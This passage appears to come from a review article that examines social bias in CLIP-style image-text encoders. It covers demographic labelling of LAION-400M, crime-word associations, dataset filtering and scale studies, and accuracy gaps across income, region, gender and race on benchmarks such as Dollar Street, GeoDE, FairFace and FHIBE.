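LAION-400M is a list of links and captions, so images drop out of it as websites change. In September 2022, the team could still download 375.7 million pairs, about 91% of the original. They labelled the people in several steps:

1. An object detector drew 276.8 million boxes around people.
2. The team discarded boxes with a side shorter than 30 pixels, because below that size automatic gender labels no longer agreed reliably with human ones. This left 199.9 million boxes in 107.5 million images.
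3. Three generative models labelled a sample of 3 million boxes as female, male, mixed or unclear. The team selected 100,000 of these, nearly all with the same label from all three models.
4. They fine-tuned a SigLIP encoder on the selection and used it to label every box.

A second classifier assigned each person to one of seven racial or ethnic groups, or to "unclear". To find training examples, the team searched the captions for country names and other terms linked to each group. They kept an image only if all three generative models chose the group the search had targeted. Both sets of labels describe how people look to others, which may differ from how they identify. The gender labels also have no non-binary category.

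Two people then checked 648 images. They and the classifier never disagreed about whether someone was male or female, but the classifier sometimes assigned a gender from clothing when the person was mostly hidden and the human checkers chose "unclear". Race was harder. The team measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which removes the agreement that chance would produce:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_{\text{observed}} - p_{\text{chance}}}{1 - p_{\text{chance}}}$$

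In the check, kappa was 0.638 between the classifier and a person, and 0.654 between the two people, so the classifier agrees with a person about as well as a second person does. Kappa is about 0.65 when, for example, two people give the same label to 70% of images and would agree on 15% by chance. People therefore often disagree, especially about who looks White, Latino or Middle Eastern.

Men appear in about 42% of the boxes and women in 35%. For more than half of the people, the classifier couldn't assign a race. It labelled 28% as White, about four times as many as the next largest group, Black people. Girrbach and colleagues also labelled CC12M, a smaller web dataset, and found a similar mix with a somewhat larger share of White people.

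### Who appears with crime words?

The team next took all images whose captions contained one of 63 crime-related words and compared each group's share of those images with its usual share:

$$\Delta = \frac{\text{share of images with crime words}}{\text{share of all images}} - 1$$

A group that makes up 4% of all images but 6% of those with crime words has a Δ of +50%. The analysis excludes images with unclear or mixed labels.

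| Group | Change with crime words |
|---|---|
| Men | +57% |
| Middle Eastern | +206% |
| Black | +51% |
| Southeast Asian | +20% |
| Latino | +19% |
| South Asian | +13% |
| White | −22% |
| East Asian | −22% |

Middle Eastern people therefore appear with crime words about three times as often as their share of the dataset would suggest. This figure doesn't show who commits crimes, or even whom the captions call criminals. The list includes words such as "arrest", "prosecution" and "terrorist", so the person in the photo may be a victim, a lawyer or a police officer. A contrastive model may still learn to associate that person with crime, since training brings the image and the whole caption together.

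The Middle Eastern figure needs extra caution because the race classifier learned that group from images found partly through place names, and many of those images may come from news about war. If the classifier learned to use uniforms or desert scenery as clues, it would label too many conflict photos as Middle Eastern and inflate the figure. The human check makes it unlikely that most of the labels are wrong, but the check was too small to rule out an error concentrated in news photos.

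The tone of the captions shows a similar pattern. Excluding neutral captions, 33% of captions for images of men were negative on a word-based sentiment score, compared with 21% for images of women. Among racial groups, Middle Eastern people had the highest share of negative captions, at 40%.

### How closely do the encoders follow the data?

Girrbach and colleagues compared data bias with encoder bias across 2,261 social categories, such as "sailor" and "homeowner", that each appeared in at least 100 captions. For each category, they measured data bias as the share of women in its images and encoder bias as the standardised difference in similarity, then fitted a straight line relating the two.

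The correlation was 0.84 when encoder bias was measured with images from LAION-400M itself, 0.80 with another set of photographs, and 0.75 with computer-generated faces. The results were similar across 12 CLIP models.

The paper's headline figure of 60% to 70% comes from squaring these correlations. Write *r* for the correlation, and $s_x$ and $s_y$ for the standard deviations of data bias and encoder bias. The best-fitting line has slope $r\,s_y/s_x$, so the variance of its predictions is

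$$\left(r\,\frac{s_y}{s_x}\right)^2 s_x^2 = r^2 s_y^2$$

Dividing by the total variance of encoder bias, $s_y^2$, gives $R^2 = r^2$. A correlation of 0.84 therefore means an $R^2$ of 0.71, so the line accounts for 71% of the variation in encoder bias across words.

This figure doesn't measure whether training makes a bias larger. The point is easiest to see with image generators, because their bias can have the same unit as the data: the share of women. Suppose that three invented generators draw people for four occupations:

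| Women in the data | Generator A | Generator B | Generator C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 35% | 5% | 5% |
| 40% | 45% | 35% | 25% |
| 60% | 55% | 65% | 45% |
| 80% | 65% | 95% | 65% |

$R^2$ does not show whether a model amplifies the bias in its training data. If generator A halves the imbalance in the data, B makes it one and a half times as large, and C draws fewer women in every occupation, a straight line can still fit each one perfectly, with an $R^2$ of 1. Girrbach and colleagues found an $R^2$ of about 0.64 for two versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion, but the slope of the line would be more useful for measuring amplification. For CLIP, even the slope is hard to interpret, because it relates a share of images to a standardised difference in similarity.

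The 60% to 70% figure is also not the share of the bias that the data cause. Some of the remaining variation is probably measurement error, and some may come from the data indirectly, as when a word picks up a gender association from other words that often appear with it. Part of the fit may not reflect stereotypes, since a word like "grandmother" would lie close to the line because of its meaning. The labelling could also strengthen the correlation slightly. If the classifier labels a firefighter in full gear as male because of the uniform, it adds its own association to the measure of data bias, and a CLIP model trained on similar images may share that association.

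The fit is also much weaker within some groups of words. Girrbach and colleagues tested 59 crime words and found that all except "felony" leaned male in both the data and the encoder. But the fitted line was poor at predicting which crime words leaned most strongly. They attribute this to the small sample. The narrow range probably matters too, since words that all lean the same way leave little variation to explain.

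The team describes its results for race as inconclusive because it had too few images of non-White people for most categories. Black and Middle Eastern people are over-represented alongside crime words in the data, and other studies have found that CLIP associates Black people with crime, but nobody has yet shown with this method that the pattern in the data causes the association in the model.

### Comparing 131 encoders

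In *Intrinsic Bias is Predicted by Pretraining Data and Correlates with Downstream Performance* (2025), Ghate, Slaughter and colleagues compared 131 CLIP models trained on 26 datasets to look for the influence of training data on bias. They measured bias with 26 embedding association tests, which adapt a psychological test of how strongly people connect two ideas.

Each test has four sets of images or texts. *X* and *Y* represent the two groups being compared, such as young and old people, while *A* and *B* represent pleasant and unpleasant things. For one item *w*, the association score is

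$$s(w, A, B) = \text{mean}_{a \in A} \cos(w, a) - \text{mean}_{b \in B} \cos(w, b)$$

The score is positive if the item is closer to the pleasant set. The effect size compares the scores of the two groups:

$$d = \frac{\text{mean}_{x \in X}\, s(x, A, B) - \text{mean}_{y \in Y}\, s(y, A, B)}{\text{std}_{w \in X \cup Y}\, s(w, A, B)}$$

Suppose two photos of young people score 0.03 and 0.01, and two photos of old people score 0.01 and −0.01. The group averages differ by 0.02, and the standard deviation of all four scores is about 0.014, so *d* is about 1.4. Dividing every score by ten would not change *d*. A high effect size therefore means the groups differ consistently, but the difference in similarity may be tiny. For two groups of equal size, *d* cannot exceed 2.

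These are the averages and standard deviations over all the models. A positive value means that the first group is closer to pleasant things:

| Comparison | Average *d* | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Musical instruments and weapons | 1.49 | 0.39 |
| Flowers and insects | 1.34 | 0.45 |
| Women and men | 0.36 | 0.46 |
| European Americans and African Americans | 0.25 | 0.55 |
| Young and old people | 0.01 | 0.74 |

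The average for age is close to zero because tests with texts tended to favour the young and tests with images tended to favour the old. All the tests measure links with pleasantness, not with crime or occupations, so they cannot directly confirm or contradict the regression on LAION-400M.

Ghate, Slaughter and colleagues then fitted a regression to all 3,406 effect sizes, predicting *d* from training dataset family, architecture family, number of parameters and dataset size, with a separate average for each kind of test. Eight dataset families had significantly higher effect sizes than the reference family, CC12M. Apple's DFN had the largest coefficient, 0.608, and the other seven ranged from 0.314 for MetaCLIP to 0.399 for CommonPool, DataComp's candidate pool. Architecture, model size and dataset size had no significant effect.

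The choice of dataset clearly predicts an encoder's measured bias, but this measure may not reflect social bias alone. Eight of the 26 tests involve flowers, insects, instruments and weapons, and on these, larger effect sizes correlated with better performance on standard tasks (0.44 to 0.82). A model that links weapons with unpleasant things more strongly may simply represent images and words better. The tests on people show no such general pattern. Better models linked European Americans with pleasantness more strongly when the test used only images (a correlation of 0.35), but they favoured women less in two of the four gender settings. Since the regression combines all the tests, some of a dataset's higher "bias" could come from the tests that don't involve people.

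The choice of reference makes this more likely. CC12M has only 12 million pairs, so models trained on it are usually weak. Its creators also replaced people's names in the captions with a general "person" token, which Ghate, Slaughter and colleagues suggest may have removed some social signals. The mix of people in CC12M is a less likely explanation for the lower effect sizes, because it closely resembles the mix in LAION-400M, according to labels produced by Girrbach and colleagues. A separate regression for the tests on people would help show which datasets increase social bias.

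### Does filtering for quality increase bias?

Ghate, Slaughter and colleagues conclude from DFN's high coefficient that learned filters, such as DFN's neural network, increase bias more than simpler rules do. But their example of a simpler method, DataComp (coefficient 0.360), also uses a neural network, CLIP, in its best filter. The reported significance tests compare each family with CC12M, so they don't establish that DFN differs from DataComp. DFN models also perform well on standard tasks, so the tests on insects and weapons may have raised their coefficient more than those of other families.

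Hong and colleagues give more direct evidence that a CLIP filter changes who appears in the data. They filtered 12.8 million pairs from CommonPool, keeping the 30% with the highest similarity. They then used Amazon's face analysis software on a sample of 100,000 images, about 11,000 of which showed exactly one face. Male faces outnumbered female ones by 42.1% before filtering and by 63.9% afterwards.

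This raises the male share from about 59% to 62%. The filter kept images of men at a rate only 3.8 percentage points higher than images of women, but the difference matters because the filter keeps a small share of both. For example, if a filter keeps 29% of the men and 25% of the women in a hypothetical pool of 1,420 men and 1,000 women, 412 men and 250 women remain. Men then outnumber women by 65%, up from 42%.

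When Hong and colleagues grouped the faces by their similarity to a set of reference photos, the filter removed the largest share of images from the Asian group and the smallest from the Black group, with the White group in between, so it did not remove every minority at a higher rate than White people. It kept 35% of the images of Black men and 29% of those of Black women. The groups reflect how CLIP represents faces, so they are only a rough guide to the demographics of the people shown.

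The filter also changed how often some words appeared with each gender. Captions containing "technology", "career" or "person" were more likely to pass if they also mentioned a man, while captions containing "queen" or "girl" were more likely to pass if they mentioned a woman. This could strengthen stereotypes in the next encoder even if the numbers of men and women stayed equal. CLIP may score image-text pairs higher when they fit its existing associations, but caption quality may also differ between websites. If technology companies write better captions for their photos of men, an unbiased measure of caption quality would produce a similar result.

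There is good evidence that filtering can make a dataset less balanced, but weaker evidence that filtered datasets produce more biased encoders. Hong and colleagues didn't train encoders on their filtered and unfiltered data. They also studied OpenAI's CLIP as a filter, while the highest coefficient in the comparison of 131 models is for a different filter.

### Do larger datasets teach stronger stereotypes?

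Models trained on larger datasets had somewhat better worst-group accuracy on tests with misleading cues, but this doesn't show how dataset size affects social stereotypes. Three studies compare CLIP models trained on LAION datasets of different sizes, and their results look contradictory.

Birhane, Dehdashtian and colleagues (2024), in *The Dark Side of Dataset Scaling*, tested models trained on LAION-400M and LAION-2B, which has 2.3 billion pairs. Their photos came from the Chicago Face Database and show 597 people with neutral expressions, all in the same grey T-shirt, who had chosen their own race and gender labels. Each encoder had to choose among "human being", four animal labels, "thief", "criminal" and "suspicious person". The table shows how often it labelled men as criminals with the smaller and then the larger dataset:

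| Encoder | Black men | Latino men | White men | Asian men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium, 16-pixel patches | 89% → 49% | 84% → 38% | 63% → 27% | 42% → 10% |
| Medium, 32-pixel patches | 99% → 80% | 98% → 51% | 89% → 33% | 89% → 10% |
| Large, 14-pixel patches | 12% → 77% | 2% → 71% | 8% → 61% | 0% → 29% |

More data made the medium encoders apply the label less often and the large encoder apply it far more often. When trained on LAION-2B, all three encoders applied it to Black men more often than to any other group.

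The large encoder's results look different once "suspicious person" is included. These are the changes in percentage points when the dataset grew:

| Group | "Criminal" | "Suspicious person" | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black men | +63 | −65 | −2 |
| Latino men | +69 | −75 | −6 |
| White men | +54 | −52 | +2 |
| Asian men | +29 | −79 | −50 |
| Black women | +20 | −5 | +15 |
| Latina women | +36 | +5 | +41 |
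| White women | +21 | +34 | +55 |
| Asian women | +7 | −18 | −11 |

For Black, Latino and White men, the encoder mostly replaced one hostile label with another. Hostile labels increased mainly among women, especially White and Latina women, and fell sharply among Asian men. The encoder still labeled most of the Black men as criminals, but these changes undermine the claim that more data made its labeling of them much worse. Birhane and colleagues warn that other labels, templates or models could easily reverse their results.

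Al Sahili, Patras and Purver (2025), in *Data Matters Most*, tested LAION models on FairFace and on PATA, a set of photos of people in scenes such as offices and laboratories. They looked at crime labels and at negative adjectives for two kinds of trait: communion, which covers qualities such as warmth, and agency, which covers qualities such as competence. Their measure, skew, is the relative gap between two groups. If $p_A$ and $p_B$ are the shares of each group that receive a label, their formula reduces to

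$$\text{skew} = \frac{\max(p_A, p_B)}{\min(p_A, p_B)} - 1$$

For race, the skew is averaged over all pairs of groups. If an encoder labels 12% of one group and 8% of another as criminals, the skew for that pair is 0.5. If it labels 2.5% and 0.5%, the skew is 4, although the gap falls from 4 percentage points to 2 and far fewer people receive the label.

When the dataset grew from 400 million to 2 billion pairs, skew rose in 14 of the 24 comparisons in the paper's table and fell in 10, although the paper states that every bias measure got worse. The comparisons cover two encoder sizes, two photo sets and six measures. The clearest increase was in the large encoder's racial skew for crime labels, which rose from 2.76 to 4.02 on FairFace and from 2.18 to 4.64 on PATA. The share of photos with a crime label barely changed, staying at 3% on FairFace and falling from 8% to 7% on PATA.

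Al Sahili and colleagues also compared LAION-400M with OpenAI's private dataset of the same size. With the large encoder, gender skew for crime labels on FairFace was 2.18 for the LAION model and 0.23 for the OpenAI model, and the gap was larger on PATA. The paper's abstract reverses the gender result, but the main text agrees with these numbers. For race, the OpenAI model had the higher skew on FairFace and the lower one on PATA. The source of the data seems to matter, but these results don't show that either dataset is fairer overall.

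### Impressions of trustworthiness

*Dataset Scale and Societal Consistency Mediate Facial Impression Bias in Vision-Language AI* (Wolfe, Dangol and colleagues, 2024) is the best-controlled study of dataset size. It covers 43 CLIP models. To measure the effect of scale, the researchers compared 27 of them, one for each combination of three architectures, three dataset sizes and three lengths of training, so a larger dataset didn't also mean a longer training run.

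They tested the models on 1,004 computer-generated faces. At least 30 people had rated each face on 34 attributes, some visible, such as hair colour, and others that no face can reveal, such as trustworthiness. The encoder's rating of a face is its similarity to one description, such as "a photo of someone who is outgoing", minus its similarity to the opposite, "a photo of someone who is shy". Wolfe and colleagues then computed the rank correlation between the encoder's ratings and the human ones. The table gives averages over nine models for each dataset size:

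| Attribute | 80 million pairs | 400 million pairs | 2 billion pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Happy | 0.76 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| Attractive | 0.28 | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| Smart | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.42 |
| Gay | 0.30 | 0.41 | 0.49 |
| Trustworthy | −0.06 | 0.04 | 0.36 |

For half of the attributes, the encoder's agreement with people rose significantly between 80 million and 400 million training pairs. Most changed little after that, but agreement about trustworthiness became substantial only with 2 billion. The rise for "happy" is probably due to better recognition of smiles. But people's judgements of trustworthiness from faces are inaccurate and often reflect stereotypes, so the rise for "trustworthy" reflects prejudice that the encoder learned from the data, rather than better recognition.

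How much people agreed about an attribute predicted the encoders' similarity to humans better than dataset size did. Across attributes, the correlation was 0.72 to 0.76, depending on the model family. This makes sense if the encoders learned these impressions from captions, since impressions that most people share will appear there more consistently. But this evidence is indirect, because Wolfe and colleagues didn't examine the captions. People also tend to agree on visible attributes such as age, which an encoder could learn more easily just because they are visible. In the regression, model size and length of training had no significant effect.

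### Why do the results on scale disagree?

The studies used some of the same models but asked different questions about them:

| Study | Images | Measure | Effect of more data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birhane and colleagues | Studio portraits | How often people receive the label "criminal" | Up for the large encoder, down for the medium ones |
| Al Sahili and colleagues | Cropped faces and people in scenes | Relative gap between groups | Up in 14 comparisons, down in 10 |
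| Wolfe and colleagues | Computer-generated faces | Agreement with human impressions | Up for some attributes, including trustworthiness |
| Ghate, Slaughter and colleagues | Images and texts for people and things | Link with pleasantness | No significant effect |

Some of these results are compatible. An encoder's ratings of who looks trustworthy can become closer to people's while its average link between race and pleasantness stays the same. Association bias also didn't change in the 100-billion-pair experiment on Google's private data, but that experiment started from a much larger dataset and used a different measure.

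The available labels explain much of the difference between the two studies' crime results, because an encoder with few reasonable options will choose bad ones more often. The large LAION-2B encoder classified 77% of Black men as criminals in the study by Birhane and colleagues, but gave crime labels to only 3% of all FairFace photos in the other. The only neutral label in the first study was "human being", which web captions rarely use for a portrait. In the second, crime and non-human labels together account for at most 13% of the photos, so other labels must have been available.

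The choice of photos also affects an audit's results. In *Social perception of faces in a vision-language model*, Hausladen, Knott and colleagues (2024) independently varied age, gender, race, expression, lighting and pose in computer-generated faces. Facial expression changed CLIP's judgements more than age did, and lighting changed them about as much as age. If one group smiles more in a set of photos, an audit could therefore mistake the effect of smiling for bias against another group. The Chicago portraits avoid this by controlling expression and lighting, but they represent ordinary web photos poorly. The photos in FairFace and PATA are closer to ordinary ones but less controlled.

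LAION-2B differs from LAION-400M in filtering as well as size. LAION's creators used a slightly lower similarity threshold for LAION-2B, so it includes pairs that the earlier filter would have rejected. The LAION-2B models that Birhane and colleagues tested had also trained on about two and a half times as many samples in total as the LAION-400M models. Wolfe and colleagues' design removes the difference in total samples but not the difference in filtering.

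### What training on altered data would add

All of these studies compare encoders that other people had already trained. They can show that encoder bias and data bias are correlated, but a dataset that contains more stereotypes may also differ in its source websites, captions and filters. An experiment would change one of these factors and hold the rest constant, much as Mayilvahanan and colleagues did when they replaced natural images with renditions and retrained CLIP.

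The new labels make such an experiment possible for gender and crime. A team could remove pairs from LAION-400M in which a crime word accompanies a man until men's share of the crime-word pairs matched their share of the whole dataset. They would replace the removed pairs with random ones that have no crime words, then train the same architecture on the original and the altered data. If direct pairings cause the association, it should be weaker in the model trained on the altered data. The size of the drop relative to the change in the data would also measure how much the data affects the encoder, which the 60% to 70% figure does not.

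A variation could test the indirect route by altering only the captions containing "thief". If the encoder's association between men and "burglar" also weakened, that would show that related words influence one another. For race, the experiment would have to add images of people from smaller groups in many different roles, because removing pairs would leave even fewer examples. Girrbach and colleagues propose controlled studies with rebalanced data for this reason. The experiments in *CLIP the Bias* already use rebalanced training data, though mainly to measure how well it reduces bias.

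The same approach would help researchers study filtering and scale. The comparison suggested for misleading cues, between filtered and unfiltered pairs from one pool, could also measure social bias. To test scale, researchers could train models on random subsets of different sizes from one dataset, which would keep the threshold and the mix of websites the same, and give every model the same number of training samples. Each condition would need several training runs with different random seeds, because a change in bias means little if two runs on identical data differ by as much.

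## Do the models work equally well for different people and places?

A model's accuracy for different people and places depends partly on which images it learned from. Changing which images are captioned with crime words might weaken a stereotype, but it wouldn't help a model recognise a stove that looks nothing like the stoves in its training photos.

A contrastive model learns what "stove" means from photos whose captions mention stoves. If nearly all of them show white enamel cookers, the model may embed a photo of a clay stove over a wood fire closer to "fireplace" than to "stove". Training does little to correct the mistake, because there are too few photos of clay stoves to affect the average loss much. Better examples may exist on the web with captions in other languages. However, *MetaCLIP 2* (Chuang, Li and colleagues, 2025) points out that most versions of CLIP learn only from English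 captions, although about half of the web is in other languages.

Average scores on standard benchmarks tend to hide these errors, because the test photos come from the same few places. Xiang, Andrews and colleagues (2025), in *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking*, list estimates of where the photos in COCO, a popular set of everyday scenes, come from. The table combines those shares with invented accuracies for two models:

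| Region | Share of COCO | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| North America | 48.3% | 90% | 92% |
| Europe | 34.2% | 90% | 92% |
| Asia and Oceania | 11.4% | 80% | 80% |
| Latin America and Caribbean | 3.1% | 80% | 80% |
| Africa | 3.0% | 60% | 45% |
| Average with COCO's shares | | 87.7% | 88.9% |
| Average with equal shares | | 80.0% | 77.8% |

A developer who looked only at the usual average would choose model B, which is wrong about more than half of the African photos.

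### Household objects in rich and poor homes

Researchers can measure such gaps with two datasets. Dollar Street has 38,479 photos of household items from 63 countries, each labeled with the household's monthly income. Researchers usually test on the 21,536 photos whose subjects match ImageNet classes. GeoDE has 61,940 photos of 40 kinds of object, taken by crowdworkers in six world regions.

In *No Filter*, Pouget, Beyer and colleagues (2024) trained a SigLIP model on English image-text pairs and tested it zero-shot on Dollar Street. The model recognised 62.4% of the objects in the richest homes, with monthly incomes of at least $1,998, but only 29.9% in homes with monthly incomes below $200.

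Some of that 32.5-point gap may come from the test. Dollar Street's topics only roughly match ImageNet classes, and more than one label can fit a photo. If a family drinks from an old tin, for instance, the answer "tin" doesn't match the dataset's label but isn't clearly wrong. Poorer homes may have more objects like that.

The gaps on GeoDE are much smaller. In the 100-billion-pair experiment, Wang and colleagues measured differences of roughly 3 to 5 points between regions. But GeoDE is an easier test, on which recent encoders score well above 90%. Its photos also come from people who could take part in a crowdsourcing project, who are probably not the poorest in their region. Comparing results from the two tests therefore can't show whether poverty matters more than geography. Using Dollar Street alone would allow a fairer comparison, because it records each home's region as well as its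 income.

### English-only or worldwide captions?

To measure the effect of the English filter, Pouget and colleagues trained models on three versions of Google's WebLI data. They trained three models per version to see how much results varied by chance, and each model processed 10 billion pairs. "Landmarks" in the table is a test with 1,542 photos of 884 landmarks in 84 countries.

| Training pairs | ImageNet | Dollar Street | GeoDE | Landmarks |
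|---|---|---|---|---|
| English only | 70.4% | 48.5% | 91.8% | 43.8% |
| Worldwide, original languages | 66.8% | 48.8% | 92.0% | 46.2% |
| Worldwide, translated into English | 68.2% | 50.0% | 92.8% | 49.5% |

Removing the filter without translating the captions made almost no difference on household objects. With translation, accuracy rose on all three geographic tests, and the gap between the richest and poorest homes shrank from 32.5 to 27.4 points. Accuracy on Dollar Street fell for North America and Europe and rose most for regions such as Africa and South America.

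Translation probably helps because the test prompts are in English. A model that learned a temple's name from Tamil captions may not connect the photo with the English name. *Multilingual Diversity Improves Vision-Language Representations* (2024) similarly argues that language differences in training data can hide the benefit of more varied images. It therefore translated all the captions in a DataComp pool of 128 million pairs into English before filtering them again.

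When Pouget and colleagues tested the image encoders alone, those trained on untranslated and translated data did about equally well. They trained a simple classifier on the image embeddings to predict the country where a GeoDE photo was taken, using up to 25 examples per country. Accuracy was 23.2% with the encoder trained on English-only data, 37.1% with the one trained on untranslated worldwide data and 36.5% with the one trained on the translated data.

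Models trained on worldwide data score lower on ImageNet partly because all the models processed the same number of pairs, so these saw fewer English ones. Pouget and colleagues recommend training on worldwide data and switching to English near the end. With the last sixth of training in English, ImageNet accuracy was 70.3%, about the same as for the English-only model, but landmark accuracy was 45.9%, which keeps only about a third of the gain on landmarks. Giving English and translated worldwide data equal weight throughout training looks like a better compromise, with 69.7% on ImageNet and 48.3% on landmarks.

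### Does ten times more data help?

Wang and colleagues used no language or quality filter for their 100 billion pairs. They drew random samples of 1 billion and 10 billion from the same collection and trained every model on 100 billion examples in total, repeating the smaller sets. These are the results for their largest encoder:

| Test | 1 billion | 10 billion | 100 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
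| ImageNet | 70.4% | 74.4% | 75.1% |
| Dollar Street, naming the object | 50.0% | 51.4% | 52.6% |
| GeoDE, naming the object | 94.0% | 95.1% | 95.2% |
| Landmarks | 51.9% | 59.9% | 61.2% |
| Dollar Street, guessing the location | 35.4% | 40.9% | 46.3% |

They conclude that the last tenfold increase helps cultural diversity much more than Western benchmarks, but the biggest gains were in guessing where a photo was taken. Accuracy at naming the objects in Dollar Street improved by 1.2 points, compared with 0.7 on ImageNet. An encoder could learn to identify a photo's location without learning to recognise the objects in it.

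The income gap hardly moved either. The table gives the difference in Dollar Street accuracy between income groups, in percentage points:

| Image encoder | 1 billion | 10 billion | 100 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 32.5 | 29.9 | 29.0 |
| Large | 29.7 | 29.8 | 30.4 |
| Largest | 32.2 | 33.0 | 32.1 |

The performance gap between income groups fell clearly only in the medium encoder, and most of that fall came before 10 billion pairs. The gap between regions on GeoDE narrowed in all three encoders between 10 and 100 billion pairs, by up to 1.2 points. Wang and colleagues' claim that scale reduces performance gaps therefore holds better for regions than for incomes.

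The choice of which image-text pairs to keep can matter as much as the number kept. Wang and colleagues used a CLIP filter to select 5 billion English pairs and compared them with a random English sample of the same size. Training on the filtered data improved results on Western benchmarks but worsened them on cultural diversity. In a separate experiment, they raised seven rare languages from a combined 0.8% of the data to 1% each. Image search improved in those languages and got slightly worse in the others.

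### Curating every language separately

Chuang and colleagues took another approach in MetaCLIP 2. They extended the concept lists behind the original MetaCLIP to more than 300 languages and matched each caption against the list for its own language. For a matched concept *c* in language *l*, the probability of keeping the pair is

$$p(c, l) = \min\!\left(1,\; \frac{t_l}{\text{count}(c, l)}\right)$$

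where count(*c*, *l*) is the number of captions that mention the concept and $t_l$ is a threshold for that language. The English threshold in MetaCLIP is 170,000. If 17 million English captions mention dogs, each has a 1% chance of selection on that basis, while a concept with 5,000 captions keeps them all. In a language with far fewer captions, even the word for "dog" might not reach 170,000, and common concepts would swamp the rare ones. The team therefore lowers the threshold until rare concepts supply about 6% of the matches, as in English. In a small test model, switching from one threshold for all languages to separate ones raised ImageNet accuracy from 61.1% to 64.7%.

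The main results are for a larger encoder. The table also includes SigLIP 2 and mSigLIP, the multilingual version of Google's first SigLIP:

| Encoder and training data | ImageNet | Dollar Street | GeoDE | Landmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mSigLIP | 80.6% | 36.0% | 94.5% | 45.3% |
| SigLIP 2 | 83.2% | 36.7% | 95.2% | 48.5% |
| MetaCLIP 2, English, 13 billion pairs seen | 80.4% | 37.2% | 93.4% | 52.8% |
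| MetaCLIP 2, worldwide, 13 billion | 79.5% | 37.2% | 94.3% | 65.8% |
| MetaCLIP 2, worldwide, 29 billion | 81.3% | 37.9% | 93.4% | 69.0% |

With the same amount of training, a model trained on worldwide data scored about a point lower on ImageNet than one trained on English data alone. With 2.3 times as much training, enough to cover as many English pairs as the English-only model had, it scored 0.9 points higher. A smaller encoder still lost 0.7 points with the longer training. Worldwide data therefore need not lower accuracy on Western benchmarks if the developer can train a large model for more than twice as long. The team didn't train the English-only model for longer, so the experiment can't show whether worldwide data are the best use of the extra computation.

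Chuang and colleagues describe the improvement on geographic tests as significant, but nearly all of it is on landmarks. Dollar Street didn't change when worldwide data replaced English data, and it rose by only 0.7 points with the longer training. (These Dollar Street scores are much lower than Google's, apparently because the teams score the test differently, so only comparisons within a table are safe.)

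Adding more languages to the training data may help models more with landmarks than with household objects, because of who puts photos online. Local websites often caption photos of a famous mosque with its name, and discarding captions in local languages removes that name from the data. A family living on $150 a month may never post a captioned photo of its stove in any language. If so, adding languages will do little to help models recognize objects in the poorest homes, and developers would have to collect photos there deliberately.

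### Recognising people

Accuracy also varies with who is in the picture. *HumaniBench* (Raza, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 generative models with questions about news photos and found persistent fairness gaps in all of them. *Reliability Challenges in Diffusion Vision-Language Models* (Atabuzzaman and Thomas, 2026) reports a more specific test. Most generative models are autoregressive, writing an answer from left to right, whereas a diffusion model starts with every position in the answer masked and fills them in over several steps.

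Atabuzzaman and Thomas asked small open models of both types to identify the gender and race of about 2,000 people in FairFace, with equal numbers from 14 groups. They used a tight crop around the face and a looser one that included some background. With the tight crop, three autoregressive models had gender gaps of 1.0 to 3.2 points, some of which could be chance. Three of the diffusion models had much larger ones. A positive number means higher accuracy for women:

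| Diffusion model | Gap with tight crop | Gap with loose crop |
|---|---|---|
| LaViDa-Dream | +13.5 | +5.8 |
| LaViDa-LLaDA | +10.3 | +3.7 |
| MMaDA | −23.3 | +0.1 |

MMaDA correctly identified 91.9% of the men and 68.5% of the women. It is hard to attribute the gender gaps to diffusion itself, because they run in opposite directions across models and MMaDA's gap disappeared when the photos showed more than the face. Atabuzzaman and Thomas acknowledge that the models also differ in their training data and language models.

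Scores for race varied even more. On the loosely cropped photos, the autoregressive model InternVL2.5 agreed with FairFace's labels 69.3% of the time and the diffusion model Dream-VL 68.1%, but MMaDA agreed only about 23% of the time. Random guessing among the seven groups would give 14%. With the tight crop, MMaDA got no Latino or Southeast Asian faces right, and LaViDa-LLaDA got 1 of 284 Latino faces (0.35%) and 3 of 284 Southeast Asian faces (1.06%).

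The two LaViDa models share an image encoder and a training procedure but use different language models, and they made different mistakes. LaViDa-Dream labelled 84% of Southeast Asian faces and 63% of Latino faces as East Asian. LaViDa-LLaDA tended to answer "Indian" or "White" instead, so the encoder can't be the only source of these errors.

### Should a model guess race at all?

FairFace's labels record how annotators perceived each face, so a score of 69% measures agreement with those annotators. People often disagree about race, as the human check of the LAION-400M labels showed. Atabuzzaman and Thomas argue that ambiguity can't explain scores near zero, because models given the same ambiguous photos made different errors. This is convincing evidence that the models favour certain labels, but it doesn't show that a model with a higher score treats people better.

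Their test also gives no credit for declining to guess, so a model that never named anyone's race would score 0%, the same as MMaDA on Latino faces. By contrast, *FairLens* (2026) tests models on 1,505 faces with questions about hiring, law and healthcare, and counts "Cannot tell" as the sound answer when a question asks for a role, trait or judgement that the face can't support.

Xiang and colleagues warn that guessing race or gender from photos can entrench stereotypes and harm people it misdescribes. Researchers need to know who belongs to which group to compare error rates between groups, which is the strongest argument for guessing. But the people in the test photos can supply those labels themselves, so the tested model doesn't need to guess them.

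### What self-reported labels change

Xiang and colleagues at Sony built FHIBE (*Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking*), a dataset of 10,318 photos of 1,981 people from 81 countries and areas. Everyone consented to the use of their photos for testing AI and described themselves. The team asked for pronouns instead of gender, because gender can be more sensitive to disclose, and for ancestry instead of race, because racial categories differ between countries. People could give more than one ancestry, such as African and European.

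On these photos, CLIP chose a gender-neutral description for 69% of people who use "he" and 38% of those who use "she". It made more gender errors when a person's hairstyle didn't fit the gender stereotype, such as long hair on a man. BLIP-2, an older generative model, misgendered people who use "she" about five times as often as people who use "he". CLIP's near-equal accuracy for men and women on FairFace is therefore a poor guide to how it performs on people whose appearance is less typical.

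The people in a photo also affect how CLIP classifies the scene. Masking them made CLIP better at recognising indoor scenes and worse at recognising outdoor ones. CLIP seems to associate people with outdoor scenes, and the effect was strongest for people of African ancestry. Because masking leaves the rest of the scene unchanged, this is stronger evidence that the people themselves influence the result than a difference in accuracy between groups would be.

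On FACET, an earlier dataset of photos labelled by annotators, models that detect people did better on lighter skin, but on FHIBE they did better on darker skin. The FHIBE team traced much of the difference to how much of the body was visible. Among photos showing most of the body, one detector's accuracy no longer differed significantly by skin tone. FHIBE's detailed labels made this explanation possible, but the two datasets also contain different photos, so self-reported labels alone may not have caused the reversal.

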